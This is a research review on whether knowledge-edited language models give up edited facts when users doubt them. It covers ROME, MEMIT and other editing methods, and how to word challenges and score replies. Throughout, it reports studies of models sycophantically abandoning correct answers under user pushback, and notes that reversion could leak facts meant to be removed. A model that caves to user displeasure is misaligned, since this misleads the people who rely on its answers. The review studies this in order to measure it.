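# Do knowledge-edited language models return to the original fact when a user doubts them?

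## What an edited fact is and what it means to doubt it

Knowledge editing changes a trained language model's answer about one chosen fact without retraining the whole model. Models learn many facts during pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to change a single fact and leave the rest alone. An edited model can give the new answer when first asked, then abandon it when the user doubts it.

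Suppose someone edits a language model so that it gives the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary, an encyclopedic dictionary of Persian, as Russian. A user asks what language the dictionary is in, and the model answers "Russian". The user replies that this can't be right and asks it to think again, and the model answers "Persian". The edit and the objection come from *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024), by Ma, Ju and colleagues, one of the few studies that challenge edited models directly. The paper includes no reply to the challenge for this example, so the final "Persian" is an illustration of the kind of reply the researchers set out to count.

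### The fact and the edit

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple, (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object. Here the subject s is the Dehkhoda Dictionary, the relation r is "language", and the object o is Persian. An edit keeps the subject and the relation and swaps the object:

(s, r, o) → (s, r, o′)

with o′ standing for Russian. So o is the original answer and o′ the new answer. The short sentence opening used to make the edit, "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is", is the direct prompt. Many editing methods alter the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Others leave the weights as they were and supply the new fact in the prompt, which makes an in-context edit.

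Ma and colleagues define the task as making the model give o′ to the direct prompt and to other wordings of the same question, without changing its answers to unrelated questions. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual tests of these three requirements as accuracy, generality and specificity, respectively. None of these tests includes a second user turn. But a user who asks "are you sure?" is still asking about the language of the dictionary, so if the edit replaced the fact, the model should still answer "Russian".

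Changing Persian to Russian is a counterfactual edit, which replaces a true answer with a false one. Such edits make for a cleaner test because an unedited model rarely gives the false answer. When Ma and colleagues put the direct prompts of CounterFact, a standard set of counterfactual edits, to an unedited Llama-2-7B-chat (a small chat model from Meta), it produced the false answer 1.1% of the time. If an edited model answers "Russian", the edit is almost certainly the reason. Edits with true targets are harder to interpret because the model may have given the true answer before the edit. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that an unedited Llama2-7B correctly answered 47.4% of the questions in one common editing dataset.

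Their own benchmark uses corrective edits, which replace a wrong or outdated answer with the right one, and it keeps only questions that the model got wrong before the edit. For example, one edit changes the answer for OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever, which is outdated, to Jakub Pachocki. Another changes the answer for the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago from Pierrepont Hill, which Llama3-8B gave, to El Cerro del Aripo.

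If doubt brings back the original answer, the consequences depend on the kind of edit. With the Dehkhoda edit, the user ends up with the truth, and only the edit has failed. With the OpenAI edit, the user ends up with the outdated name, and the doubt has undone a deliberate correction. Ma and colleagues show one dialogue of this second kind, in which a model edited with an up-to-date fact went back to the old one after several turns. This single case shows that corrective edits can be undone, but not how often it happens.

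Counterfactual and corrective edits should also be kept apart because they may differ in how much of the model's other knowledge supports the original answer. A counterfactual edit leaves the model with everything else it learned about the dictionary, from its Iranian compiler to its publisher in Tehran, and all of this still supports the answer "Persian". The model probably learned much less that supported "Pierrepont Hill". An outdated fact may have an intermediate amount of support, since years of text named Sutskever in the post. A reversion rate measured on counterfactual edits may well overstate how fragile corrective ones are, though this is a conjecture.

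Datasets record the true object as o, but a given model may never have known it. Ma and colleagues found that the unedited Llama-2-7B-chat completed only 31.8% of the CounterFact prompts with the recorded o, and 57.0% when the prompt included worked examples showing what sort of answer to give. If a model never answered "Persian" before the edit, it is hard to call a later "Persian" a return. From here on, "the original answer" means whatever the model answered before the edit, true or false.

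### Ways of doubting an answer

A challenge is a user turn that questions the model's answer without giving evidence. Challenges vary in how much they give away.

The mildest challenge is bare doubt, such as "are you sure?", which neither calls the answer wrong nor suggests another. The FlipFlop experiment used this wording on unedited models. According to Tran's summary in *Not One Belief* (2026), the question alone made models change their answers, and accuracy fell. A denial says that the answer is wrong but offers no alternative, as in Tran's "I think that's wrong". A leading challenge names another answer, often the original one, as in "But I'm pretty sure it's Persian."

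The two main studies of edited models fit this scheme imperfectly. Ma and colleagues use a denial, which insists that the answer "is something else", and a leading challenge, which names the original answer. The leading challenge also writes the model's agreement ("Yes! you are right") before asking for the answer again, which puts much more pressure on the model than a user's suggestion would. Huang and colleagues first deny the answer ("Your answer to the original question is wrong"), then ask a yes-or-no question that names the *new* answer. Neither study asks a plain "are you sure?", though it must be among the most common things a doubtful user types.

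In unedited models, the wording of a user's doubt clearly matters enough to give different kinds of doubt separate names. Tran split each follow-up into the stance the user takes and any answer the user supplies, and found that the direction in which the model's answer changed depended almost entirely on the supplied answer. Stating the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing with the model. Denying the model's answer without supplying another made its answers less stable but didn't move them toward any particular alternative.

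In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had ten frontier models commit to verdicts on short moral vignettes, then replayed the conversation with different lines of pushback. Some lines asserted the opposite verdict, while others only disputed the one given. The ranking of models by how easily they were moved was similar from one assertive line to another (an average rank correlation of 0.82) and from one civil dispute to another (0.88), but the average correlation between the two types was −0.01. A model that readily changes its verdict when a user states a contrary opinion may therefore barely move when a user only objects. GPT-5-mini shifted by 38.1 percentage points under a fairly confident opposing opinion and by 4.7 under a hedged dispute. The study tested moral verdicts rather than facts, and none of the models had been edited, but the result is a reason not to average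 over challenge types.

The distinction matters more for edited facts. If the user suggests the original answer, "Persian", and the model then says "Persian", it may simply have copied the word. Tran found that on two question sets, when Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B models moved from a wrong answer to the right one after a user had stated it, they repeated the user's string exactly in 70% to 91% of cases. If the user asks only "are you sure?" and the model answers "Persian", the word can't have come from the user, so the answer is much better evidence that the model still retains the original fact.

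### Flip, reversion, sycophancy

A flip is any change of answer after a challenge, and a reversion is a flip back to the original answer. If the original answer was "Persian" and the edited model says "Russian", a change to "Arabic" after the user challenges it is only a flip, while a change to "Persian" is also a reversion. Scoring can easily miss this difference. A model that replies "No" when asked whether El Cerro del Aripo is the highest point has abandoned the new answer, but its reply doesn't show whether it has gone back to Pierrepont Hill.

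In this report, "reversion" means a return to the original answer after a challenge. Ma and colleagues use the word more loosely, counting any output that contains the original answer, even after long passages of background text in which no user has doubted anything. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024), a survey of the pitfalls of editing, repeats their claim that edited models may revert, and more readily for popular facts, so it adds no independent evidence.

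"Flip" and "reversion" describe what the model said, whereas "sycophancy" is a claim that the model said it because it gave way to the user's stated view or displeasure without good reason. Sycophancy can occur without an edit. For example, an unedited model says that the Dehkhoda Dictionary is in Persian, the user says he is pretty sure it's in Russian, and the model apologises and agrees.

Published definitions of sycophancy differ, and they leave gaps when applied to edited models. *SPINE* (2026), a test of models under sustained pressure, counts a collapse as evidence of sycophancy only if the model first stated the correct position. The edited model's first answer, "Russian", is false, so its change to "Persian" could never count under that rule. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as an answer change caused by the user stating a belief, which excludes a change prompted by "are you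 sure?" because that question states no belief.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that changing an answer is often right, and that whether a change was warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer is true. On this view, Persian being correct is not enough to justify the change made by the model in the opening conversation. If the model dropped "Russian" only because the user was unhappy, the change was sycophantic even though the new answer was true. If the challenge led it to re-examine what its weights still encode about the dictionary, it had a reason to change even though the user supplied none. The transcript is the same in both cases. Huang and Zhang make a related complaint about flip rates in general, which count corrections and capitulations together.

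### Two questions and three suspects

How often does a user's doubt make an edited model return to the original answer, and is that more often than doubt makes an unedited model abandon a fact it learned in pretraining?

A reversion rate on its own is weak evidence about editing, because ordinary models also drop correct answers when users push. If an edited model gives up "Russian" four times in ten, and the same model would have given up "Persian" just as often before the edit, then the edited fact is about as firm as any other, and the weakness lies in how the model handles doubt. If the unedited model would have kept its answer nearly every time, the edit is at fault. In one dialogue from Ma and colleagues, a model edited to say that Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery* contradicted itself under questioning, while the same model without the edit kept to the factual answer when doubted. One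 dialogue can't establish a rate, and no published study appears to have measured both rates for the same model on the same facts.

The answer matters most to people who correct outdated facts. Scialanga and colleagues, who all work at the insurer AXA, give the example of a customer-facing chatbot patched with updated information. Customers question what chatbots tell them, so a patch is of little use if it fails at the first sceptical reply. The answer also matters to people who test whether an edit worked, because expressing doubt may expose an original answer that the direct prompt no longer draws out. This is more important when the edit was meant to remove information, and Ma and colleagues point out that reversion could disclose information meant to stay confidential. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, now report results on the two doubt prompts from the 2024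 study alongside the standard measures of editing success, though they use GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, which are old and small by current standards.

If the original answer does come back, there are three suspects, and more than one may be at work in the same reply.

The original fact may survive in the weights, with the edit holding it down rather than erasing it, as Ma and colleagues concluded. (For an in-context edit this is true by construction, since nobody touched the weights.)

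The model may defer to users, and would then drop an edited fact for the same reason that it drops a true one.

Alternatively, the edit may have damaged the model, making its answers about the subject and related topics so unstable that any further prompting could change them. In that case, "Persian" is only one of the answers it might give.

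## Making the edit and checking that it took

Editing methods store the new answer in different places, so anyone who plans to challenge an edited model should know which method produced the edit. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is worth understanding in detail because other methods build on it and researchers still use it. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applied ROME to GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B.

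### How ROME writes a fact

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each one. At every layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to that vector, and the feed-forward layer adds the result of a computation on the token's own vector.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the components that matter when a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements. They added noise to the subject's name, which tended to make the model lose the answer, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The effect was strong in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring feed-forward output there raised the right answer's probability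 by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

ROME therefore edits a feed-forward layer, which it treats as a key-value store. The first half of the layer turns the token's vector into a key vector, k. The second half, a matrix W, turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state. If the key represents the Dehkhoda Dictionary, the value carries some of what the model has learned about it. ROME changes W so that it returns a different value for the same key.

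ROME finds the key by running the model on short texts that end with the subject's name, reading the key at the name's last token, and averaging the results. By that token, attention has gathered the whole name into one vector. ROME averages because the key varies slightly with the text before the name.

Finding the new value takes an optimisation. Let p be the direct prompt, "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is", and let x₁ to x_N be short random texts to put in front of it. ROME substitutes a trial vector z for the feed-forward layer's output at the last subject token, and adjusts z to minimise

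L(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log Q(o′ | xⱼ + p) + KL( Q(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) )

P is the unedited model's probability distribution, and Q is the same model's distribution with z substituted. The first term falls as the new answer, "Russian", becomes more likely after the direct prompt. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It keeps the model's continuations of p′, "Dehkhoda Dictionary is a", close to what they were, so that the edit doesn't distort the model's general representation of the subject. If the unedited model tended to continue p′ with "Persian", this term would also help preserve that continuation, though the term's weight is small in practice (Ma and colleagues used 0.0625). The best z becomes the new value v.

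So far no weight has changed. ROME now replaces W with W′:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the target value and the value the layer currently gives. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys that the layer produces on ordinary text, so C describes which directions those keys usually take. In practice, researchers estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia. The superscript T turns a column vector into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. The denominator is a single number that sets the size of the change. A column vector times a row vector gives a matrix of rank one, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing.

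Multiplying W′ by k cancels the denominator, so W′k = v exactly. Among all matrices that satisfy this condition, W′ disturbs the existing key-value pairs least, measured by squared error.

By the same algebra, the layer's output for another key q changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by (kᵀC⁻¹q)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). The output changes by almost all of v − Wk when q is close to k, and by almost nothing when q is unrelated to k. This keeps the edit local, but it also means the edit has its full effect only when the dictionary's name produces roughly the key that ROME used.

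ROME leaves the other layers unchanged. Meng and colleagues believe that a range of middle layers contributes to recalling a fact. If so, v must outweigh whatever the unedited layers still add in favour of "Persian". The edit also works in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the dictionary doesn't necessarily change its answer when someone names a language and asks for its dictionaries.

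Editing a model requires choosing which layer to change. In GPT-2 XL, edits generalised best around layer 18, while Ma and colleagues edited layer 5 of Llama-2-7B-chat. *CounterMoral* used the default layer in EasyEdit, a software package for model editing, without running causal tracing, the noise-and-restore procedure. Skipping that step may matter little, since Huang and colleagues cite work by Hase and others which found that causal tracing gives no insight into which layer is best to edit.

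### Several layers, or ordinary training

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which builds on ROME but spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first finds the hidden state at the last of these layers that would produce the new answer, much as ROME finds v. It then edits the layers in order, starting with the lowest. With six layers, the first edit aims to close a sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and the target, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last aims to close all that is left. MEMIT recomputes the hidden states after each edit because changing one layer alters what the later layers receive.

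The weight change at each layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the keys of the facts being edited, R holds the changes in value that the layer should make, and C₀ summarises the keys of existing knowledge, multiplied by a weight λ. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the main difference from ROME: ROME forces the new association to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT fits it by least squares and so balances it against the old ones. With a single edit, the formula delivers only s/(1 + s) of the change intended for a layer, where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. Raising λ shrinks s and weakens the edit.

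Two edits made with MEMIT can differ in strength if their settings differ. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) sets λ to 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for LLaMA, and edits different layers in the two models. A report of a challenge test should therefore include λ and the layers edited.

MEMIT's compromise helps when there are many edits. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J produced the wanted answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the edits one at a time. With only a few edits, ROME's changes carried over better to reworded prompts, and Meng and colleagues attribute this to ROME's exact constraint.

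FT-L and FT-M both fine-tune a single feed-forward layer, training it further by gradient descent, but they use different losses. The difference shows when the new answer is several tokens long, as in the corrective edit to "El Cerro del Aripo". As Huang and colleagues describe it, FT-L uses the prediction at the end of the prompt to make all the answer's tokens likely, and it limits how far the weights can move. FT-M predicts each answer token from the prompt and the answer tokens before it, as in ordinary training, and leaves the prompt's own tokens out of the loss. When Ma and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, the model gave the new answer to the direct prompt in 55.9% of cases with FT-L and in all cases with FT-M. Poor results from "fine-tuning" may therefore simply be due to FT-L's loss.

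LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can use the same ordinary loss, but it freezes the original weight matrices and trains pairs of small ones, whose products it adds to the originals. Its results depend on the training settings. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) tuned LoRA for batches of 16 edits and found that this hurt its performance at other batch sizes.

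Two comparison methods leave the original weights unchanged. The first, in-context editing, puts the new fact in the prompt, either alone or, in a version called IKE, with worked examples of when to apply an edit and when to ignore it. The second, GRACE, attaches a codebook to one layer. The codebook stores hidden states from edited questions, along with replacements that lead to the new answers, and a separate rule determines whether it is used for a given input. If the codebook isn't used after a user challenges the answer, the model answers from its original weights. For in-context edits, the tester should record whether the new fact is still in the prompt when the user objects.

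### What the methods optimise

All the methods that train or calculate new weights aim to make the new answer follow the direct prompt. ROME and MEMIT broaden this slightly with their random prefixes. In ROME's usual setting, as Ma and colleagues describe it, there are 20 prefixes, ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10, which the model generates from common opening words such as "The" and "Because". (Meng and colleagues, in the original ROME paper, instead mention 50 sequences of 2 to 10 tokens.)

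None of these prefixes is a user's objection, and they all come before the model answers, whereas a user objects after it has said "Russian". If the model then repeats "Russian", the edit has held in a situation that its objective didn't include.

In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a later objection can't alter the hidden states at "Dehkhoda Dictionary" in the user's first question, and the edit's effect there remains. The objection can, however, change how later tokens use that information. It may also repeat the dictionary's name after a dispute, in a context quite unlike the short prefixes, and the key at this second mention may lie further from k. A tester with access to the weights can measure how far the key has moved.

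### Choosing facts the model knew

Ma and colleagues drew their facts from three datasets. CounterFact contains 21,919 counterfactual edits, each with reworded prompts and with questions about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. zsRE comes from a question-answering task called zero-shot relation extraction. Researchers used it to insert correct answers in the MEMIT paper, but Ma and colleagues used it to insert alternative ones. MQuAKE-T contains facts that changed in Wikidata, a public database, between April 2021 and April 2023.

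Before making a counterfactual edit, the tester should check whether the model gives the original answer. Of the three models Ma and colleagues examined, Llama-2-7B-chat had the highest recall on CounterFact, but it was still low. GPT-J recalled 29.5% of the original answers from the direct prompt and 47.9% with worked examples, while GPT-2 XL recalled 18.2% and 34.5%, respectively. On zsRE, Llama-2-7B-chat recalled only 20.9% from the direct prompt.

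Some of these failures come from the form of the reply. Without worked examples, a model may complete "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is" with a remark about how rich the language is, without naming it. Worked examples make this less likely, so they allow a better test of the model's factual recall. Even with them, Llama-2-7B-chat missed 43% of the recorded answers.

Including facts that the model didn't know before the edit distorts the reversion rate. Suppose a tester edits 1,000 facts, of which the model knew 570, and 200 of the known ones revert after a challenge. The rate is 20% of all the edited facts but 35% of those the model knew. It makes sense to ask each question in several wordings before the edit, keep the facts on which the model answers consistently, and report how many were dropped.

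Corrective edits need the opposite check, that the model was wrong before the edit. To build the HalluEditBench benchmark, Huang and colleagues started with 143,557 Wikidata triples across 26 topics. They removed triples that shared a subject and relation but had different objects, because a question like "What country has diplomatic relation with Canada?" has many right answers, and a model that gives a different one from the triple isn't necessarily wrong. They turned the remaining triples into questions, put them to each model, and kept those where its answer differed from Wikidata's. This left 12,619 errors for Llama2-7B, 13,210 for Llama3-8B and 14,366 for Mistral-v0.3-7B, from which they sampled about 2,000 per model.

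With Llama2-7B, FT-M scored about 100% on three older datasets but only around 60% on questions the model had verifiably answered wrong. One wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the right one, because before any edit the models answered some other versions of these questions correctly. A tester should record the wrong answer itself, such as "Pierrepont Hill", and check that it recurs when the question is reworded. If it doesn't, the model has no stable original answer to revert to.

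A fact's popularity also affects the test. Ma and colleagues measured it by the subject's monthly Wikipedia views, the subject's number of links in Wikidata, and the number of two-step Wikidata paths between subject and object. The editing datasets contained more subjects with roughly 100 to 1,000 views a month, whereas ordinary question-answering datasets contained more with 10,000 to 100,000.

They then compared ROME and MEMIT edits to facts of different popularity. On direct prompts, success stayed high and fell only slightly as popularity rose, but on reworded prompts it fell much further. For the most popular facts, ROME's success was about 14 percentage points below its average when popularity was measured by page views, and 21 points below when it was measured by Wikidata links. For MEMIT, the gaps were 11 and 13 points.

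A likely reason is that models remember obscure facts less well, so the new answer has less to compete with. This makes an editing method look sturdier on CounterFact than it would on facts that people ask about. The experiment varied the wording of the question and not the user's doubt, so it is only indirect evidence about whether edits survive a user's challenge. Popularity is also a poor substitute for testing recall, because the correlation between the two was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 within each type of relation. A tester should check recall fact by fact and report results for popular and obscure facts separately.

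### Confirming that the new answer comes out

After the edit, the model should produce the new answer in text that it generates freely. The standard CounterFact score is less strict and counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. Unedited GPT-2 XL already meets this criterion on 22.2% of records. The choice of score can also change which method looks best. Pohl and colleagues found that MEMIT led the methods they compared on GPT-J when they ranked the two answers. When they searched generated text instead, MEMIT trailed two methods that put the new fact in the prompt.

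Ma and colleagues used the stricter test, checking for the new answer in the first sentence the model generated. On Llama-2-7B-chat, ROME and MEMIT both passed on 99.9% of CounterFact's direct prompts. On the 13B version, MEMIT passed on only 85.8%, so about one edit in seven had failed before a user expressed any doubt.

A search of generated text needs a length limit. In one example from Pohl and colleagues, the model completed "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" with the Italian Parliament. Several sentences later, it said he was born in Rome, and the program counted "Rome" as a match. Checking only the first answer avoids such false matches.

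The direct prompt is also the easiest question for an edited model. On CounterFact's reworded prompts, the success rates of ROME and MEMIT on Llama-2-7B-chat dropped to 74.7% and 78.2%. GRACE scored highest of the seven methods in HalluEditBench on the question used for the edit, but it did worse than the unedited model on other versions of the question.

Open-ended prompts can also reveal a shallow edit. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the ROME version of GPT-2 XL produced text saying that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The FT-L version produced text about vaccines for one prompt, but its output for another said that he had discovered radium.

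A user would probably ask "What language is the Dehkhoda Dictionary in?" rather than type the opening of a sentence, so a challenge test should begin with a question, in the same chat format as the rest of the conversation. If the edited model replies "Persian", the edit has failed to generalise, and a "Persian" after the challenge is not a reversion. The tester should count reversions only where the first reply was "Russian".

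## Wording the challenge and scoring the reply

Once the edited model has answered "Russian", the tester has to choose the user's next message and decide how to score the reply.

### Four ways to challenge the answer

To challenge the Dehkhoda edit, the user can simply express doubt, deny the answer, or suggest a different one. The suggestion can be the original answer ("I think it's Persian") or an unrelated third answer ("I think it's Arabic").

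If the user only expresses doubt, the model can repeat the edited answer, "Russian". If the user says the answer is wrong, a model that goes along with its users has to give a different one. The difference between the two reversion rates therefore shows how much the claim of an error adds. Neither message mentions the original answer, "Persian", so if it appears in the reply, it came from the model.

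A leading challenge that names the original answer can't show whether the model would return to that answer on its own. It measures how readily the model accepts the answer when a user suggests it, which depends on both the model's memory of "Persian" and its general tendency to adopt whatever a user suggests. Suggesting a third answer, such as "Arabic", helps to separate the two. If a model accepts "Persian" 70% of the time and "Arabic" 65% of the time, it is mostly just following the user. If it accepts "Arabic" only 20% of the time, something in the model favours "Persian". The comparison is fair only if the third answer is plausible, so the tester should pick one to which the unedited model gave about the same low probability as "Russian", the edited answer. If the user suggests "Arabic" and the model replies "Persian", the model has produced the original answer without the user naming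 it.

Even then, "Persian" could be a guess, since a model might infer the language from the dictionary's Iranian-sounding name. Some relations, such as those about continents, also have very few possible answers, so a model that abandons the new answer will sometimes give the original by luck. To estimate how many apparent reversions are lucky guesses, the tester can edit and challenge the facts dropped earlier because the model didn't know them, using the same procedure. The recorded true answers to these facts should appear mainly through guesswork, so the rate at which they appear provides the estimate.

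### The user's stance and the answer string

Tran independently varied two parts of the user's second message, the user's stance (asking again, agreeing, or saying that the answer was wrong) and the answer it contained (correct, wrong but plausible, or none). The first turn was the same in every condition. In the main run, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an unedited open model, answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly.

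| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | 4 | 12 |
| Asks again and warns against needless changes | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states the correct one | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
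| Challenges the answer and states a wrong one | 0 | 30 |

Corrections depended mostly on whether the user stated the correct answer. Stating it fixed 57 errors, stating it along with a denial fixed 65, and a denial alone fixed 12. The pattern held when Tran replaced the messages with 27 everyday rewordings. On average, 2.6% of the questions went from wrong to right when the user named no answer, compared with 27.5% when the user named the correct one. "I think it's" followed by the correct answer worked about as well as a blunt statement, while "I think you might be off" had very little effect.

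A denial that named no answer made the model abandon 71 right answers, nearly as many as the statement of a wrong answer did, so the user's stance alone was enough to dislodge an answer. A wrong answer persuaded the model less often when it came with a challenge, so a sterner message doesn't always have more effect. A denial may well dislodge "Russian" in an edited model too, and what the model says next depends on what other answers it still has.

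Tran's unedited models rarely switched to the correct answer, presumably because they seldom knew it. They kept all 81 wrong answers when asked once to answer again, and they corrected none in a fresh chat. When the third turn stated the correct answer, they corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the phrasing. In two preregistered replications on four models, each message without an answer string corrected fewer than 15% of such errors under the main scoring rule. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports similar correction rates for two very small models. Under pushback, they changed a wrong answer to the right one in 12.5% and 14.0% of cases, although they gave up right answers in 41.8% and 43.1%.

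An edited model differs because it gave the original answer before the edit. If bare doubt brought "Persian" back much more often than one time in seven, guessing would be a poor explanation. The comparison is loose, because the questions differ and the models made these errors without any editing. Flips and reversions also need separate comparisons. The flip rate will usually be higher even if the model is equally likely to change its answer in both cases, because a right answer can change into many wrong ones but a wrong answer can change into only one right one.

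Tran's experiments used short English questions and mostly models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a different method in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. They examined SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections made before a model answers with objections made after. At the two mildest levels of objection, only the earlier objection named an answer, so the comparison could not separate the effect of timing from the effect of naming an answer. Gupta and colleagues added a version in which the later objection also named one. On multiple-choice questions, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14.1 percentage points on Qwen3-4B and 48.9 on Llama-3.1-8B.

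The effect also depended on whether the user was right. When Qwen3-4B had answered correctly and the user named a wrong option, the model chose that option 1.0% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the user named nothing. When it had answered incorrectly and the user named the right option, it chose that option 42.4% of the time, compared with 13.8% when the user named nothing. If a leading challenge names the original answer, that answer is correct after a counterfactual edit and wrong after a corrective one. Any difference between the two kinds of edit under this challenge could therefore come from whether the suggestion is true, even if both hold equally firmly.

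Leading challenges can also be too strong to be informative. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), chat-tuned models answered questions they knew, and then a user wrote "I think the answer is X". The models followed the suggestion on 61% to 100% of the questions. If unedited models already give way that often, such a challenge can show little added effect from editing. "Are you sure?" left more room to detect one. On the fifth of questions that each model answered most firmly, it made the models abandon 6% to 52% of their answers.

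A test with room for only one challenge should use bare doubt. A denial is the natural second choice, and the two leading challenges are most useful together.

### The form and length of the reply

Letting a model answer freely is the best way to find out what it recalls. A multiple-choice list that includes the original answer, "Persian", gives that answer to the model, as a leading challenge does. Huang and colleagues score the robustness of edits by the share of "yes" replies, which doesn't show what the model says in place of the new answer. Huang and Zhang also found that pushback itself tends to shift models toward "no" on yes/no questions.

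How much the model may write before it commits to an answer also matters. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested this on three sizes of Qwen3 and on OLMo-2 7B, all unedited, using two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU (academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science). For the first answer, the program supplied the opening "The answer is (" and took the letter the model gave the highest probability. The user then wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which combines a denial with bare doubt. The model could reply freely for up to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens, after which the program added "Final answer: (" and read the letter the same way.

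| Model and questions | Token limit | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 → 1,024 | 8.4% → 13.6% | 12.3% → 43.2% | −1.3 → +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 → 1,024 | 13.0% → 12.6% | 21.8% → 43.1% | −2.6 → +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 → 1,024 | 3.6% → 3.6% | 21.3% → 49.6% | −0.1 → +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 → 1,024 | 16.9% → 19.7% | 27.3% → 33.7% | +1.2 → +2.2 |

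With a short limit, doubt looked useless or slightly harmful. With a long one, the Qwen models became more accurate after the challenge, mainly because they corrected far more of their errors. Lee expresses the net effect as

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

where a is the accuracy before the challenge, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers that it loses. Doubt raises accuracy only if a is below c/(c + k). OLMo-2 7B on ARC-Challenge was above this point, with an accuracy of 76.6% against a threshold of 74.2%, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, though the margin of error easily includes no change.

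Accuracy is a poor score for edited models because the same loss of edited answers would raise it in a counterfactual test and lower it in a corrective one. If a tester counts only successful edits, every new answer in a counterfactual test is false, so a is 0 and the formula gives Δ = c. In a corrective test every new answer is true, so a is 1 and Δ = −k. Lee's results also suggest that longer replies could raise the reversion rate of counterfactual edits, where reverting corrects the answer, and change that of corrective edits much less. This prediction is extrapolated from unedited models.

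In Lee's design, the models gave their first answer without writing any reasoning but had up to 1,024 tokens for the second. Lee ran no neutral turn with the same limit, so some of the corrections may have come from the chance to reason rather than from the user's doubt. A test of edited models should allow as much writing before the first answer as before the second.

The effect of very short replies varies by model. When Lee also supplied the opening of the second answer, so that OLMo-2 7B couldn't write anything first, the model never changed its answer. With full replies, it lost 19.7% of its right answers on MMLU and opened 80% of its replies with a concession to the user. Gupta and colleagues found the reverse for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave in 80.1% of the time when the challenge told it to reply with only a letter, up from 59.5% without that instruction.

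The position of a format instruction also matters. When Gupta and colleagues moved it from the challenge to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. Neither shift is conclusive on its own, but the difference between the models was statistically significant. It is safest to put any format instruction in the same place in every condition, and to use the same limit and wording for the edited and unedited models.

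Replies cut off by the token limit need to be counted separately. In Lee's experiment, a 256-token limit cut off 83% of Qwen3-4B's replies. Models that write out their reasoning first are especially likely to hit the limit. In one of Tran's early runs, Qwen3 reached a 64-token limit while it was still reasoning, and a simple request to answer again seemed to correct 40 answers, a result Tran withdrew.

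### The neutral turn

Some models change their answer whenever they have to give it again. To find out how many reversions the challenge causes, the tester needs a neutral-turn control, which is the same conversation with the challenge replaced by a user turn that expresses no doubt.

A control turn that doesn't itself change the model's answer is hard to write. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of debates between language models, compared two ways of asking a model to repeat an answer. A neutral request changed 8.8% of answers, and an explicit instruction to reconsider changed 16.7%. A control that asks the model to "think again" is already a mild challenge, so it would hide part of the effect the tester wants to measure.

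A control can also make the challenge look more damaging than it was, if it encourages the model to keep its answer. Two of Tran's prompts would do this. The main request to answer again included the sentence "Do not change your answer unless you are sure you were wrong." After it, 5 of the 119 right answers were lost, compared with 12 after "Again, briefly." Only 2 were lost after an emphatic agreement, in which the user repeated the answer and called it correct.

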